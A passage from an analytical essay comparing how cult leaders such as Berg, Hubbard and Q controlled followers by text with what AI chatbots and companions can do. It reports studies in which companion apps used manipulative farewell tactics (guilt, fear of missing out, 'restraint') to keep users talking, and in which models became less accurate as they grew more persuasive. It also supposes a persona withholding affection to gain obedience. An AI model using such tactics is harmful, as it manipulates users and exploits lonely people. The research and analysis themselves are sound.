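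Berg announced in 1972 that his letters were the "Voice of God Himself". Christianity Today's *The Children of God* (1977) reported that 800 colonies in seventy countries printed the letters and gave them out on street corners. In *Family behind closed doors*, Fowler writes that the letters covered every detail of life in the communes. Even senior members knew little about him beyond the letters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Children of God Founder Dies, Sect Says* (1994), a spokeswoman who had belonged for 23 years did not know which country he had died in. She had learned of his death from his widow by telephone.

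In 1976 Berg introduced "flirty fishing", in which members, mostly women, used flirtation and often sex to convert outsiders. He had first tried it with a small circle on the island of Tenerife, then sent everyone else explicit instructions by letter. The group estimated that its members had been physically intimate with more than 200,000 people by the time the practice ended in 1987, though nobody outside the group could check that figure. Even if it is far too high, many members did something intimate and risky because a man they had never met wrote that God wanted it.

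Berg also wrote that God did not forbid sex with children. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says that this never became policy, and Shepherd and Shepherd, whom the group's leaders had invited to meet them, report that researchers found its children healthy. But in 1995 an English judge, Lord Justice Ward, found that adults in the group had widely abused children, and he blamed Berg's teachings. Fowler's *Grandmother loses battle for 'child of God'* reports that he let a mother in the group keep her son only after accepting that the group had renounced those teachings.

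For most of the 1970s, Berg led through a hierarchy as well as his letters. A "shepherd" ran each colony, regional shepherds supervised the colonies, and directors, some of them Berg's relatives, supervised the regions. A member who ignored a letter had to answer to someone in the same house. In January 1978, after reports that these leaders were mistreating members and living off their money, Berg dismissed the whole hierarchy and had his letters sent directly to everyone.

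This came close to an experiment in leading by text. Recruitment dropped sharply, and the group shrank for the first time. By 1980 its homes averaged as few as four people, and ties between homes had weakened. In 1981 Berg created a new hierarchy and weekly meetings for neighbouring homes. But flirty fishing continued throughout, so supervision may have mattered more for holding the group together than for getting committed believers to obey. The effect of leading by text is hard to isolate, because some leaders left in anger and Berg told members to lie low after the mass deaths at Jonestown in November 1978.

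Berg's successors closed the communal homes in 2010 and turned the group into a mainly online community. Borowik writes in *From Radical Jesus People to Virtual Religion* that the group has since struggled to recover its cohesion and sense of purpose. Adult membership fell from 5,400 to 1,410 by December 2021, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Family International Timeline (2010-Present)*. The leaders had also dropped many of the old doctrines, so the loss of the communal homes only partly explains the decline.

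### Hubbard at sea and in hiding

Hubbard lived apart from most Scientologists but kept a small group around him. From 1967 he lived on ships with the Sea Organization, whose members wore naval uniforms and pledged a billion years of service. In 1968 he began using the crew's children as messengers, including girls of eleven and twelve. They carried his orders around the ship, imitating his tone of voice, and the crew had to obey them as they would him. Crew members threw offenders overboard as punishment.

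Scientologists on land knew L. Ron Hubbard through books, photographs, taped lectures and a large body of written policy. Local staff applied the policy, and the Guardian's Office, with its numbered orders, was part of this system.

In 1980 Hubbard disappeared with a young couple, Pat and Annie Broeker. Annie had been one of his first messengers. They travelled around California in a motorhome and in 1983 settled on a ranch, where he died in January 1986. He forbade the church's managers to visit, so his orders reached them through the Broekers. By then, former messengers held senior posts and could enforce them.

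Whoever carries a hidden leader's messages can also alter or invent them. In 1982 Hubbard's estranged son asked a California court to declare his father dead or incompetent. Hubbard answered with a signed statement bearing his fingerprints, and the judge accepted that he was alive. Ordinary Scientologists never received such proof with an order. Controlling the messages did not guarantee the leadership, however. Pat Broeker, who had controlled them, looked like a possible successor after Hubbard's death, but David Miscavige had the staff's support and pushed him aside.

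### QAnon

QAnon began in October 2017 on 4chan, an anonymous message board. An author who signed as "Q" claimed to be an official with access to secrets and predicted that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. She was not arrested, but Q kept posting and had written nearly 5,000 posts by December 2020. Many were only a few words or a string of questions. The posts hinted that President Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers and would soon have them all arrested. By the summer of 2020, QAnon groups and pages on Facebook had millions of members and followers.

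Q's followers could verify only that a post came from someone with the right password. In 2022, two teams of language analysts compared Q's posts with other people's writing. Both concluded that Paul Furber, a South African software developer, had probably written the early posts, and that Ron Watkins, who helped run the site Q later used, had then taken over. Both men deny it. If the analysts are right, Q kept its audience after a different person began writing the posts.

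Q never met followers or appointed anyone to supervise them. Followers themselves collected the posts, which they called "crumbs", and argued over their meaning in forums and videos. When a prediction failed, someone usually offered another interpretation, and the most popular interpreters gained audiences of their own. Trump also partly made up for Q's absence. He was a visible hero who held rallies, and followers searched his speeches and gestures for confirmation.

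The clearest order from Q came in June 2020, when a post told followers to take an oath. Many filmed themselves reciting it, including Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. They were obeying an unknown author, but the oath was legal and took a minute to recite.

Followers committed much more serious crimes, but Q had not ordered them. In June 2018 Matthew Wright blocked the bridge beside the Hoover Dam with an armoured truck. He demanded an official report that followers believed the government was withholding, and was later sentenced to nearly eight years in prison. In March 2019 Anthony Comello shot dead Francesco Cali, a reputed Mafia boss, in New York. Comello's lawyer said Comello had meant to make a citizen's arrest because he thought Cali belonged to the conspiracy. A judge later found Comello unfit to stand trial. Douglas Jensen wore a Q shirt when he chased a police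 officer through the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he told the FBI that he wanted Q to get the credit. But Trump had called the crowd to Washington, and Q had posted nothing for four weeks.

These cases resemble the anticipatory obedience that Kershaw described, except that the people who acted were not rewarded. Q could prompt a few people among millions of readers to act but could not choose who acted, what they did or when.

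| What stood in for presence | Berg | Hubbard | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier personal contact | Early recruits | Ship's crew and early students | None |
| Local leaders who enforced the text | Shepherds, except from 1978 to 1981 | Church staff and messengers | None |
| Photographs and recordings | Few; drawings often hid his face | Many | None |
| Followers interpreting together | In shared homes | Discouraged; staff had to apply the text exactly | Online, on a huge scale |
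| What followers did at the leader's direction | Moved abroad, gave up careers, had sex with strangers | Worked for years for very little pay | Recited an oath |

### What can an AI do with text alone?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, is the largest study of how far an AI can change strangers' opinions by text. It reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion 10.6 points more than a control condition, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The changes that made models more persuasive also made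 them less accurate. In a follow-up with one model a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

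The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters whom they had coached in the meantime. Although the model can out-argue a world champion, these results suggest it is more like a very fast, well-read advocate than a guru. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

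### A letter to thousands or a reply to one person

Berg sent everyone the same letters. If a reader had a doubt that a letter did not address, a shepherd had to deal with it or it remained. A chatbot can answer the doubt itself, at any hour. The Science study measured part of this advantage by comparing participants who talked with a model to participants who read a fixed 200-word message from it. With one model, conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message, and with another it was 52 per cent more persuasive.

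Giving models information about a participant's views or background, so that they could tailor their arguments, added surprisingly little, less than half a point on average. This may understate what a companion could do, since a user who has confided in it for a year has told it much more than a few facts about age and politics. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit of conversation comes from being able to respond to what the other person says, whoever they are.

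A leader's letter to a commune had an advantage over an AI companion's private reply, because everyone knew that the others had read the same instruction. They could discuss it, act together and notice who held back. A private reply is easier to hide from relatives and police, but the user cannot draw courage from knowing that thousands of others have received the same order.

### From opinion to action

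Leaders need followers to act, and a change of opinion is a poor guide to whether they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI changed opinions most when it supplied facts about the issue, but this approach raised signing the least. It produced more signatures when it helped people plan when and how they would act, or led them through a series of small commitments.

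The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause. It mainly prompted action among those who already did, and Berg's readers were more like this second group. They had joined, given up their jobs and accepted him as a prophet before most of the letters arrived, so a letter only had to get people who were already committed to do a particular thing. An attached user who already believes in a mission would be in a similar position, so how well an AI persuades strangers is a poor measure of what a persona could get that user to do.

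AI can also persuade people to give more money. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by less than 7. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) likewise found that language models' appeals for donations outperformed people's. About four and a half months after the conversations, however, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

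All these acts required little of participants. The petition study included one tedious task, in which participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. No researcher has asked participants to leave a job, marry a stranger or break the law, and ethics boards would hardly allow it. The results therefore don't show how quickly an AI's influence fades as acts become more demanding, and the clicking task is only weak evidence that it fades at all.

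Participants in these experiments had also agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 Americans get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned some of them to a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation, or about one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group by 0.36, or 21 points.

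Forty per cent of the people who used the secretly instructed chatbot never came across the subject, and those who did usually saw only a couple of sentences about it. Even so, users of that version found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. These results are good evidence that a company could not quietly steer a whole population by changing a few instructions. They are weaker evidence about companions, because a persona that says it loves its user and needs help doesn't need to wait for an opening or hide the request.

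### What does presence add?

Followers can get a sense of intimacy, a mission and detailed instructions from text. Berg's members received all three by post, and some users find the first two in a chatbot. A leader's physical presence adds influences that act on the body or depend on other people being in the room.

Touch most clearly requires someone to be present. Berg's recruits experienced his "love" through members who danced and slept with them, which letters could not replace. Surveillance depends less clearly on presence. A shepherd could see whether someone had gone out preaching that day, while a chatbot usually has only the user's word. But a user who gives a chatbot access to their location, messages and bank account would be easier to watch than most members of a commune, at least while their phone is on.

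Collective ritual is weaker online. Q's followers could watch one another take the oath on video, but nobody stood beside them waiting for them to speak. Physical threats also need someone who can carry them out. Hubbard's crew could throw a man into the sea, whereas a persona can threaten to end the relationship but cannot physically confine anyone.

The leader did not have to provide any of this in person. Shepherds, messengers and housemates did it for Berg and Hubbard. Q had nobody in those roles, and although followers took an oath, only a few committed crimes, which no post had ordered. Most users of AI companions live among people who don't know the persona's wishes and would try to talk them out of anything dangerous.

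## What does the group do that the leader cannot?

Most people who join a high-demand group meet its members long before they meet its leader, if they ever do. They often like the members before they believe the doctrine, and may later live and work with them. An AI companion can offer affection and even a doctrine, but its user usually talks to it alone.

### Friends first, belief later

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) studied a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark changed the names, but the group was an early American branch of the Unification Church. They observed it from early 1962 to mid-1963, when it had 21 converts, and proposed seven conditions for conversion. Three described the person before they met the group: lasting distress, a habit of looking to religion for solutions, and a sense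 of being a religious seeker. The other four were a turning point such as a failed exam or a move, a bond with a member, weak ties to outsiders, and intensive daily contact with committed members.

The bond usually came before belief. One convert, a former seminary student whom Lofland and Stark call Lester, spent weeks trying to reconcile the doctrine with his intellect after he had turned his life over to the group's missionary, "Miss Lee". They wrote that final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Personal ties could also pull people away. A newly married student left in tears because his wife was unhappy with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He didn't lose his belief until months later.

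Stark and William Bainbridge found a similar pattern among Mormons in 1980. According to *Networks and Religion* (2014), missionaries converted about one in a thousand of the strangers they called on, but close to one in two of the people they met in the home of that person's Mormon friend. Recruiting advice told Mormons to make friends with people first and to avoid discussing religion while doing so. Friendship doesn't account for the whole gap between the two rates, because someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's home is probably already interested.

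Later researchers kept only part of the seven-step model. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) found little support for it as a whole in a Buddhist movement in America. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies and found that two conditions held up best: bonds with members and intensive contact with them. *Sects & Stats* (Lewis, 2014) adds that converts do not always first hear of a group through friends or relatives. But friendships made after that first contact may still determine who stays.

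Ties to outsiders also seem to matter. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) followed 104 people through a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops in the United States. After the first two days 71 per cent dropped out, and 9 per cent eventually joined. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church than the late dropouts, though only about nine people joined. In Barker's British study, where nine in ten workshop guests never joined, only 4 per cent were full-time members two years later, according to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984).

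### From believer to "deployable agent"

Lofland and Stark distinguished "verbal converts", who sincerely professed the faith, from "total converts", who gave it their time and money. Six of the seven conditions were enough to produce a verbal convert, but only daily contact with total converts turned that person into a "deployable agent", someone the group could send out to work for it.

Five people in and around a rural hamlet verbally agreed with Miss Lee, but none committed fully until many months later, after she moved into the home of two of them, a few dozen yards from two others. Another woman resisted eleven months of pressure to give up her private apartment. Within two months of moving in with the group, she was wholly dedicated, and she later returned to Germany as its missionary. Believers who lived apart from the others remained "partisan spectators". People who agree to move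 in may already be more committed than those who refuse, so shared housing was probably not the only cause.

Housemates gave a new member constant practice in seeing the world as the group did. They explained small everyday events as part of a battle between good and evil spirits, and when someone's faith wavered, others were there to help. Members handed over their wages from menial jobs, and two women had left their husbands and children, so a newcomer could see that people really did live this way.

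A chatbot could be as available as the housemates and interpret every event for a user. But it has no wages or family to give up, so it cannot show the user by example that such a sacrifice is possible.

### Why do harsh demands strengthen some groups?

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty American communes founded between 1780 and 1860, nine of which lasted at least 25 years. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she described six practices that bound members to the successful ones:

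- **Sacrifice:** members gave up comforts such as alcohol or sex, which made membership seem more valuable.
- **Investment:** they handed over money and labour that they could not easily get back.
- **Renunciation:** they loosened ties to outsiders, and sometimes to spouses and children.
- **Communion:** they shared work, meals and rituals.
- **Mortification:** they gave up their old identity through confession and criticism.
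- **Transcendence:** they felt part of something greater, often through awe of a leader.

Rajneesh's followers did most of these things when they worked long hours, gave money and dressed alike. Kanter's comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect, because a commune that lasted for decades also had more time to develop these practices.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained why demands that look self-defeating can help a group. Much of what a congregation offers, such as lively worship and help in a crisis, depends on what its members contribute. A free rider enjoys these benefits while adding little. Suppose membership is worth 10 units to a devoted member and 3 to a free rider. If a strange dress code lowers each value by 4, the devoted member is still 6 units better off inside than outside, but the free rider is better off leaving. Once the free riders have gone, the average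 member contributes more, and membership may become worth more than 10 to those who remain. Besides driving out free riders, a ban on outside amusements leaves members with fewer other ways to spend their time.

In *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly*, Stark and Iannaccone (1997) applied this theory to the Witnesses, whom they called the fastest-growing religious movement in the Western world. They argued that strictness strengthened Witness congregations by removing free riders, though they also credited the movement's internal networks and its fit with local religious cultures. One thriving group is limited evidence, because many strict groups have failed and overly harsh demands will drive away devoted members too.

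The makers of an AI companion do not have this free-rider problem, because a user who half believes in a persona does not spoil it for anyone else and may still pay for a subscription. The company therefore has little reason to make the persona demanding.

### Members who watch and members who tell stories

Members of a group can enforce its rules on one another. Everton's review *Networks and Religion* explains that this works best in dense networks, where most of a person's friends also know each other. In such networks, misconduct is easier to notice, gossip can damage a reputation, and a rule-breaker risks losing several friends at once.

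This pressure can work on people who have little faith. Everton cites a 1979–80 survey of Black Americans. In the rural South, where the church was the centre of community life, 41 per cent attended a few times a month, compared with 21 per cent outside the South. The researchers proposed that some people went just often enough to keep their standing. The survey fits that explanation but does not prove it, since its only measure of social ties was how often people saw their friends.

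Some groups monitor members more directly. The New York Review of Books describes Chris Edwards, a recruit at a Unification Church camp in California. When he phoned home, another member kept her ear close enough to listen. A few weeks later he was teaching newcomers. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker recalls that members discussed things with her that they could hardly discuss with anyone else, because they regarded outsiders as satanic and other members might feel obliged to report their doubts to a leader.

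Followers also build up the leader's reputation. Barker (2018) calls this "charismatisation" in *The Unification Church*. Members told stories about the early life of the church's founder, Sun Myung Moon, and about how deeply he felt God's suffering. People who had heard him speak said he had looked straight at them and known what they were feeling. Some who had never seen him in person believed he knew them. Moon would have sounded boastful if he had said this himself. An AI persona that calls itself wise has the same problem unless other users vouch for it.

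### What does a person lose by leaving?

The more of a member's relationships lie inside a group, the more they lose by leaving. Everton reports Stark and Bainbridge's figures for a group that expected the world to end soon. Of the leaders' close relatives, 14 per cent left early, compared with 25 per cent of members related only to the leaders' relatives and about two-thirds of those with no family in the group. Relatives may also have shared the leaders' beliefs more strongly, but the difference is large.

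After two years at Rajneeshpuram, a foreign follower might have given the commune her savings and married an American member to stay in the country. By comparison, a man who has talked to an AI companion every evening for two years might still have his home and job.

| What is at stake | She leaves the commune | He deletes the app |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Needs somewhere to sleep that night | Keeps his home |
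| Work | Loses her job and has no recent outside employer | Keeps his job |
| Money | Might have to sue to recover it, as Helen Byron did | Loses the rest of his subscription |
| Relationships | May lose nearly all her friends, and her husband if he stays | Loses the companion but keeps his other relationships |
| Immigration status | Risks deportation if the marriage was a sham | No change |
| Purpose | Loses a shared mission and must explain two years of her life | May lose a routine or a private mission |
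| Return | Needs the group's permission | Can usually install the app again |

He may grieve deeply, and for a lonely person the companion may be the most important relationship on the list. But most of his life does not depend on the app, while the commune supplied nearly everything she had. He would be worse off if he had left his wife or quit his job for the persona. Deleting the app would not bring back either, and he would have to admit he had given it up for nothing.

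A group can make leaving even harder by shunning former members. Jehovah's Witnesses limit contact with expelled members, and Scientologists practice "disconnection", which means breaking off contact. The company behind an AI companion can't make a user's relatives stop speaking to him, though it can close his account.

### What can a companion supply alone?

A companion can at least make it harder to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and in five of the apps, 37 per cent used at least one of six manipulative tactics.

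| Tactic | How the companion replies | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back or refusing permission to go | 13% |
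| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The rate ranged from 59 per cent for PolyBuzz to 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics, so the technology does not make them inevitable. The results do not establish that the other companies designed the replies deliberately, since a model can learn clinging language from its training.

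De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye as instructed, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. The most effective was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. People who saw it sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a neutral reply. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is accurate, but it amounts to an extra minute or two.

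Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but guilt and enjoyment did not. Guilt may have played no part because people had known the chatbot only briefly. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, which suggests that it doesn't depend on attachment. Neither experiment shows how a plea not to leave would affect someone who had loved the companion for a year.

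Companies also risk losing users when their chatbots cling too hard. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 74 after one in which the chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm. A commune can survive such resentment for longer because its members have much more to lose by leaving.

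### Does regular use create dependence?

In a longer trial, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Their measure of emotional dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

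Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent with it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonely may have used the chatbot more.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence about cause. After the researchers allowed for time spent, people in both voice groups were less dependent than those who used text, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Discussing set personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than choosing a topic freely. Confiding in a chatbot every day therefore does not necessarily create a stronger bond.

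On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial does not show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. Dependence started low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and average use was about five minutes a day. Most participants had never used a companion app. The 2026 experiment by Velez and colleagues followed people for longer, but it measured political opinions rather than attachment.

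### A bond that keeps people talking

Neither study measured obedience. Someone can need a companion every night and still refuse to lend it money. De Freitas and colleagues came closest to testing a command, because one of the manipulative goodbyes was "No, you're not going." They read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after such a goodbye. About 75 per cent of these people repeated that they were leaving, so the tactics delayed them but didn't change their minds. Many were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

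Stark and Bainbridge's classification of new religions helps explain the difference. As the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society summarises it, an audience cult's consumers make no significant commitment, and a client cult sells services to people who are only moderately involved. A cult movement tries to meet all its members' spiritual needs. Most users of AI companions resemble an audience or clients. Rajneesh also had readers who bought his books but never moved to Oregon.

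A persona could still use a strong bond to control a user if it made its affection conditional. It might turn cold until the user did as it asked, or say that only a disloyal partner would refuse. Such a threat would work best on someone with few other relationships, like the people who joined the Unification Church in Galanter's study. To find out how well it works, researchers would have to measure what attached users give up at a companion's request, rather than how long they spend in the app.

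### Can online communities replace the group?

Many users of AI companions know one another online. Fang and colleagues mention a Reddit forum on the subject with 2.3 million members. Such a forum can make an unusual attachment seem normal, and its members can comfort someone whose family disapproves. They can also vouch for an AI persona, as Moon's followers did for him.

They can also warn people off. After one of De Freitas's experiments, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit. Other participants called their versions "clingy" or "possessive", and one compared the chatbot to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. These people were not attached users, but the thread is an example of a community weakening a persona's influence.

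Peer pressure needs a shared demand, a way to see who has met it and something to lose by refusing. Most companion users don't share a demand, because each has a separate persona with its own history. The communities around spiral personas came closer to having one, since their members shared a mission. Even then, other members usually see only what a user chooses to post, and someone who disappoints them can leave or return under a new name.

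Members could close some of these gaps by meeting in person, sharing their chat logs or pooling money. If they rented a house together, they could watch one another and make leaving expensive. They would then be a high-demand group led by a chatbot, with members enforcing its instructions.

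## What power do confessions and intimate disclosures give?

Members of high-demand groups often tell the group things that nobody else knows. Confessing can tie people to whoever hears it. It can also leave a confessional record, a stored account of their secrets that others can later use. Users of AI companions confide a great deal without pressure from a group, and companies store much of what they say.

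### How confession binds people

Lifton called one of his eight features of a totalist environment the "cult of confession". He accepted that confessing can bring relief, a sense of closeness to others confessing, and sometimes self-knowledge. But a totalist group never stops demanding confessions, even to things people have not done. Keeping a thought private becomes immoral because the group claims to own the whole person. A member who confesses on these terms accepts the group's right to judge and forgive. Lifton thought there was no greater emotional bondage than this control over a person's guilt.

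Demanding confessions also partly defeats its own purpose. Members start to perform their confessions, giving up small secrets to protect larger ones, and they develop new secrets, such as resentment of the group. A leader who has heard every member confess may therefore know less about their doubts than he thinks.

Someone who tells an AI companion about an affair may feel the same relief. But most companions don't demand confessions or condemn what users tell them, so users have less reason to seek their forgiveness. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, daily confiding did not by itself make people more dependent. A persona would come closer to Lifton's description if it told users that their doubts were shameful and that only it could absolve them.

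### Scientology's counselling files

Scientology's central practice is auditing, a kind of one-to-one counselling. The auditor asks probing questions while the member is connected to an E-meter, which *Wollersheim v. Church of Scientology* (Johnson, 1989) calls a crude lie detector. Bitter Winter compares auditing to Christian confession but notes that an auditor, unlike a priest, takes notes and keeps them in a folder. Gerald Armstrong, a former member, estimated in *Declaration of Gerald Armstrong* (1984) that a thousand hours of auditing had produced more than two feet of files. He said he had joined partly because Scientologists promised that nobody would pass on what he said or use it against him.

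On 16 December 1969 Mary Sue Hubbard ordered intelligence staff in Scientology's Guardian's Office, which later infiltrated US government agencies, to find infiltrators and disaffected members. *Are the Confidential Confessional Folders really Confidential?* (Harrington, 1995) reproduces the order with hostile commentary. Staff were to make "full use of all files", including "processing files", which are auditing records, and to keep information on suspects for use if those people attacked Scientology. The order made a religious record available for intelligence work, though it contained no instruction to blackmail anyone or publish a confession.

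Other staff read the folders as well. In *Affidavit of Janie Peterson*, Peterson recalls hearing that auditing was as confidential as confession to a priest. After joining the staff, she learned that students, disciplinary staff and the Guardian's Office all went through the files. In a later lawsuit, the church acknowledged that 259 of its personnel had access to one former member's files.

The Church of Scientology denies any breach of trust. Its *Is Information Divulged During Auditing Sessions Always Kept Confidential?* answers, "Absolutely and without exception." *Petition for Rehearing*, by the church's lawyers Lieberman and Hertzberg (1991), defends security checks, in which members answer questions about their wrongdoing, as voluntary confessionals with a spiritual purpose.

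The petition was part of the church's case against Armstrong, who had given his lawyers private papers about Hubbard. The judge ruled for Armstrong in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Memorandum of Intended Decision* (1984), which says that the 1969 order directed the culling of confidential files. The judge wrote that former members who testified were "still bound by the knowledge" that the church held their confessions and was capable of intimidating them. Danielson (1991), in *Church of Scientology v. Armstrong*, upheld the judgment. Lieberman and Hertzberg objected that the courts had repeated Armstrong's fears as facts. Their objection matters in judging what the church did, but members who believed the threat could still feel its effect, even though it did not stop these witnesses from testifying.

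Larry Wollersheim's lawsuit provides better evidence that the church used a member's confidences against him. Johnson found substantial evidence that Scientology leaders shared what Wollersheim had said in auditing and used it to plan a campaign against him after he left. Scientologists quit his photography business or refused to pay their bills, and it went bankrupt. The church said staff had shared what he said only to get advice from more experienced Scientologists. The appeal court held that the jury could reject this explanation, but it cut the damages from $30 million to $2.5 million.

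Wollersheim continued with auditing for years although it was harming him. The court attributed this to other threats, including physical restraint, retaliation and a bill for discounted courses that could reach $50,000. In his case, the confessional record seems to have been more useful for punishing him than for keeping him in the church.

### Signed blank pages at Peoples Temple

Peoples Temple was an American church led by Jim Jones. More than 900 people died in November 1978 at Jonestown, its settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison that Jones had told them to take. Years earlier, its leaders had collected false confessions from members, including confessions to child abuse, and had members sign blank sheets of paper. According to San Diego State University, anyone in the leadership could fill in and date these sheets at any time.

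San Diego State University's *Signed Blank Pages* explains how Peoples Temple could silence defectors with blank pages they had signed as members. If a defector caused trouble, the Temple could type a confession above the signature and send it to a newspaper. Few people would believe an accusation that the Temple misused money if the accuser appeared to have confessed to raping a child. Leaders could therefore threaten even people who had nothing to hide.

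Jones, his wife and two of his sons also signed blank pages. The Temple was unlikely to blackmail its own leader, so some of the sheets were probably for ordinary paperwork. But former members told Good Morning America that Jones manipulated them with blackmail. It is hard to tell how many kept quiet for this reason. Deanna Mertle left in 1975 and did not speak to the press until 1977. She may have feared what the Temple would do with her signed papers, but the delay could have had other causes. She and at least two other prominent defectors, Tim Stoen and Deborah Layton, eventually accused the Temple in public.

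### NXIVM's collateral

NXIVM was a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses. Its founder, Keith Raniere, headed a group within it called DOS, in which women called "slaves" obeyed other women called "masters". Recruiters presented DOS as a women's group and hid his role.

Before a woman could learn about DOS, she had to hand over "collateral". This could be nude photographs, rights to property, or letters accusing relatives of crimes, whether or not the accusations were true. She then had to keep adding to it. Masters branded many of the women with a symbol that contained Raniere's initials, and films of the branding became collateral too.

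The masters held this material, and the women understood that it might become public if they left or talked. They ran errands, followed very restrictive diets and answered messages at any hour. One woman, who testified as Nicole, said she feared the release of her collateral, so she obeyed an order to go to Raniere for what turned out to be a sexual encounter.

Raniere's lawyers argued that the women had joined freely and that nobody had released any collateral. If they were right about the collateral, the threat alone was enough to make women obey, though not all of them. Another woman refused to have sex with Raniere and left. In June 2019 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted him on all seven counts, including sex trafficking, attempted sex trafficking of the woman who left, forced labour conspiracy and racketeering. The jury also found extortion proven as part of the racketeering. A judge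 sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

DOS collected secrets mainly to hold them over people. Scientologists confided in an auditor because they wanted help, and the danger came from what others later did with the notes. Most chatbot users are in a position closer to the Scientologists'.

### What do chatbots remember?

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied what ChatGPT had kept about 80 regular users, who obtained copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 memories, which are short notes that ChatGPT saves for use in later conversations. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of them without an explicit request from the user, as OpenAI's policy allows. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they may have missed a few.

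| What the memory contained | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Something about the user's mental state, such as a desire, belief or emotion | 52% |
| Personal data as European law defines it | 28% |
| Data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health | 7% |

One memory recorded a user's fear of failure, especially in major career decisions. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, so the health data suggests that this training often fails. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the memories. On the legal categories, its labels matched the researchers' about 74 per cent of the time.

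About 84 per cent of the memories were based directly on what the user had said, while others were guesses. In one example from *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (Yildirim, 2026), someone asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is reasonable but could be wrong, and a wrong guess about someone's marriage or health would matter more.

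The participants regularly used a general-purpose chatbot but were not selected for attachment to it, and attached users may well have disclosed more. ChatGPT's memory has also changed since the study. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that continually updates a profile of each user's preferences, goals and circumstances. Users can read a summary of the profile, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit some of what the system uses.

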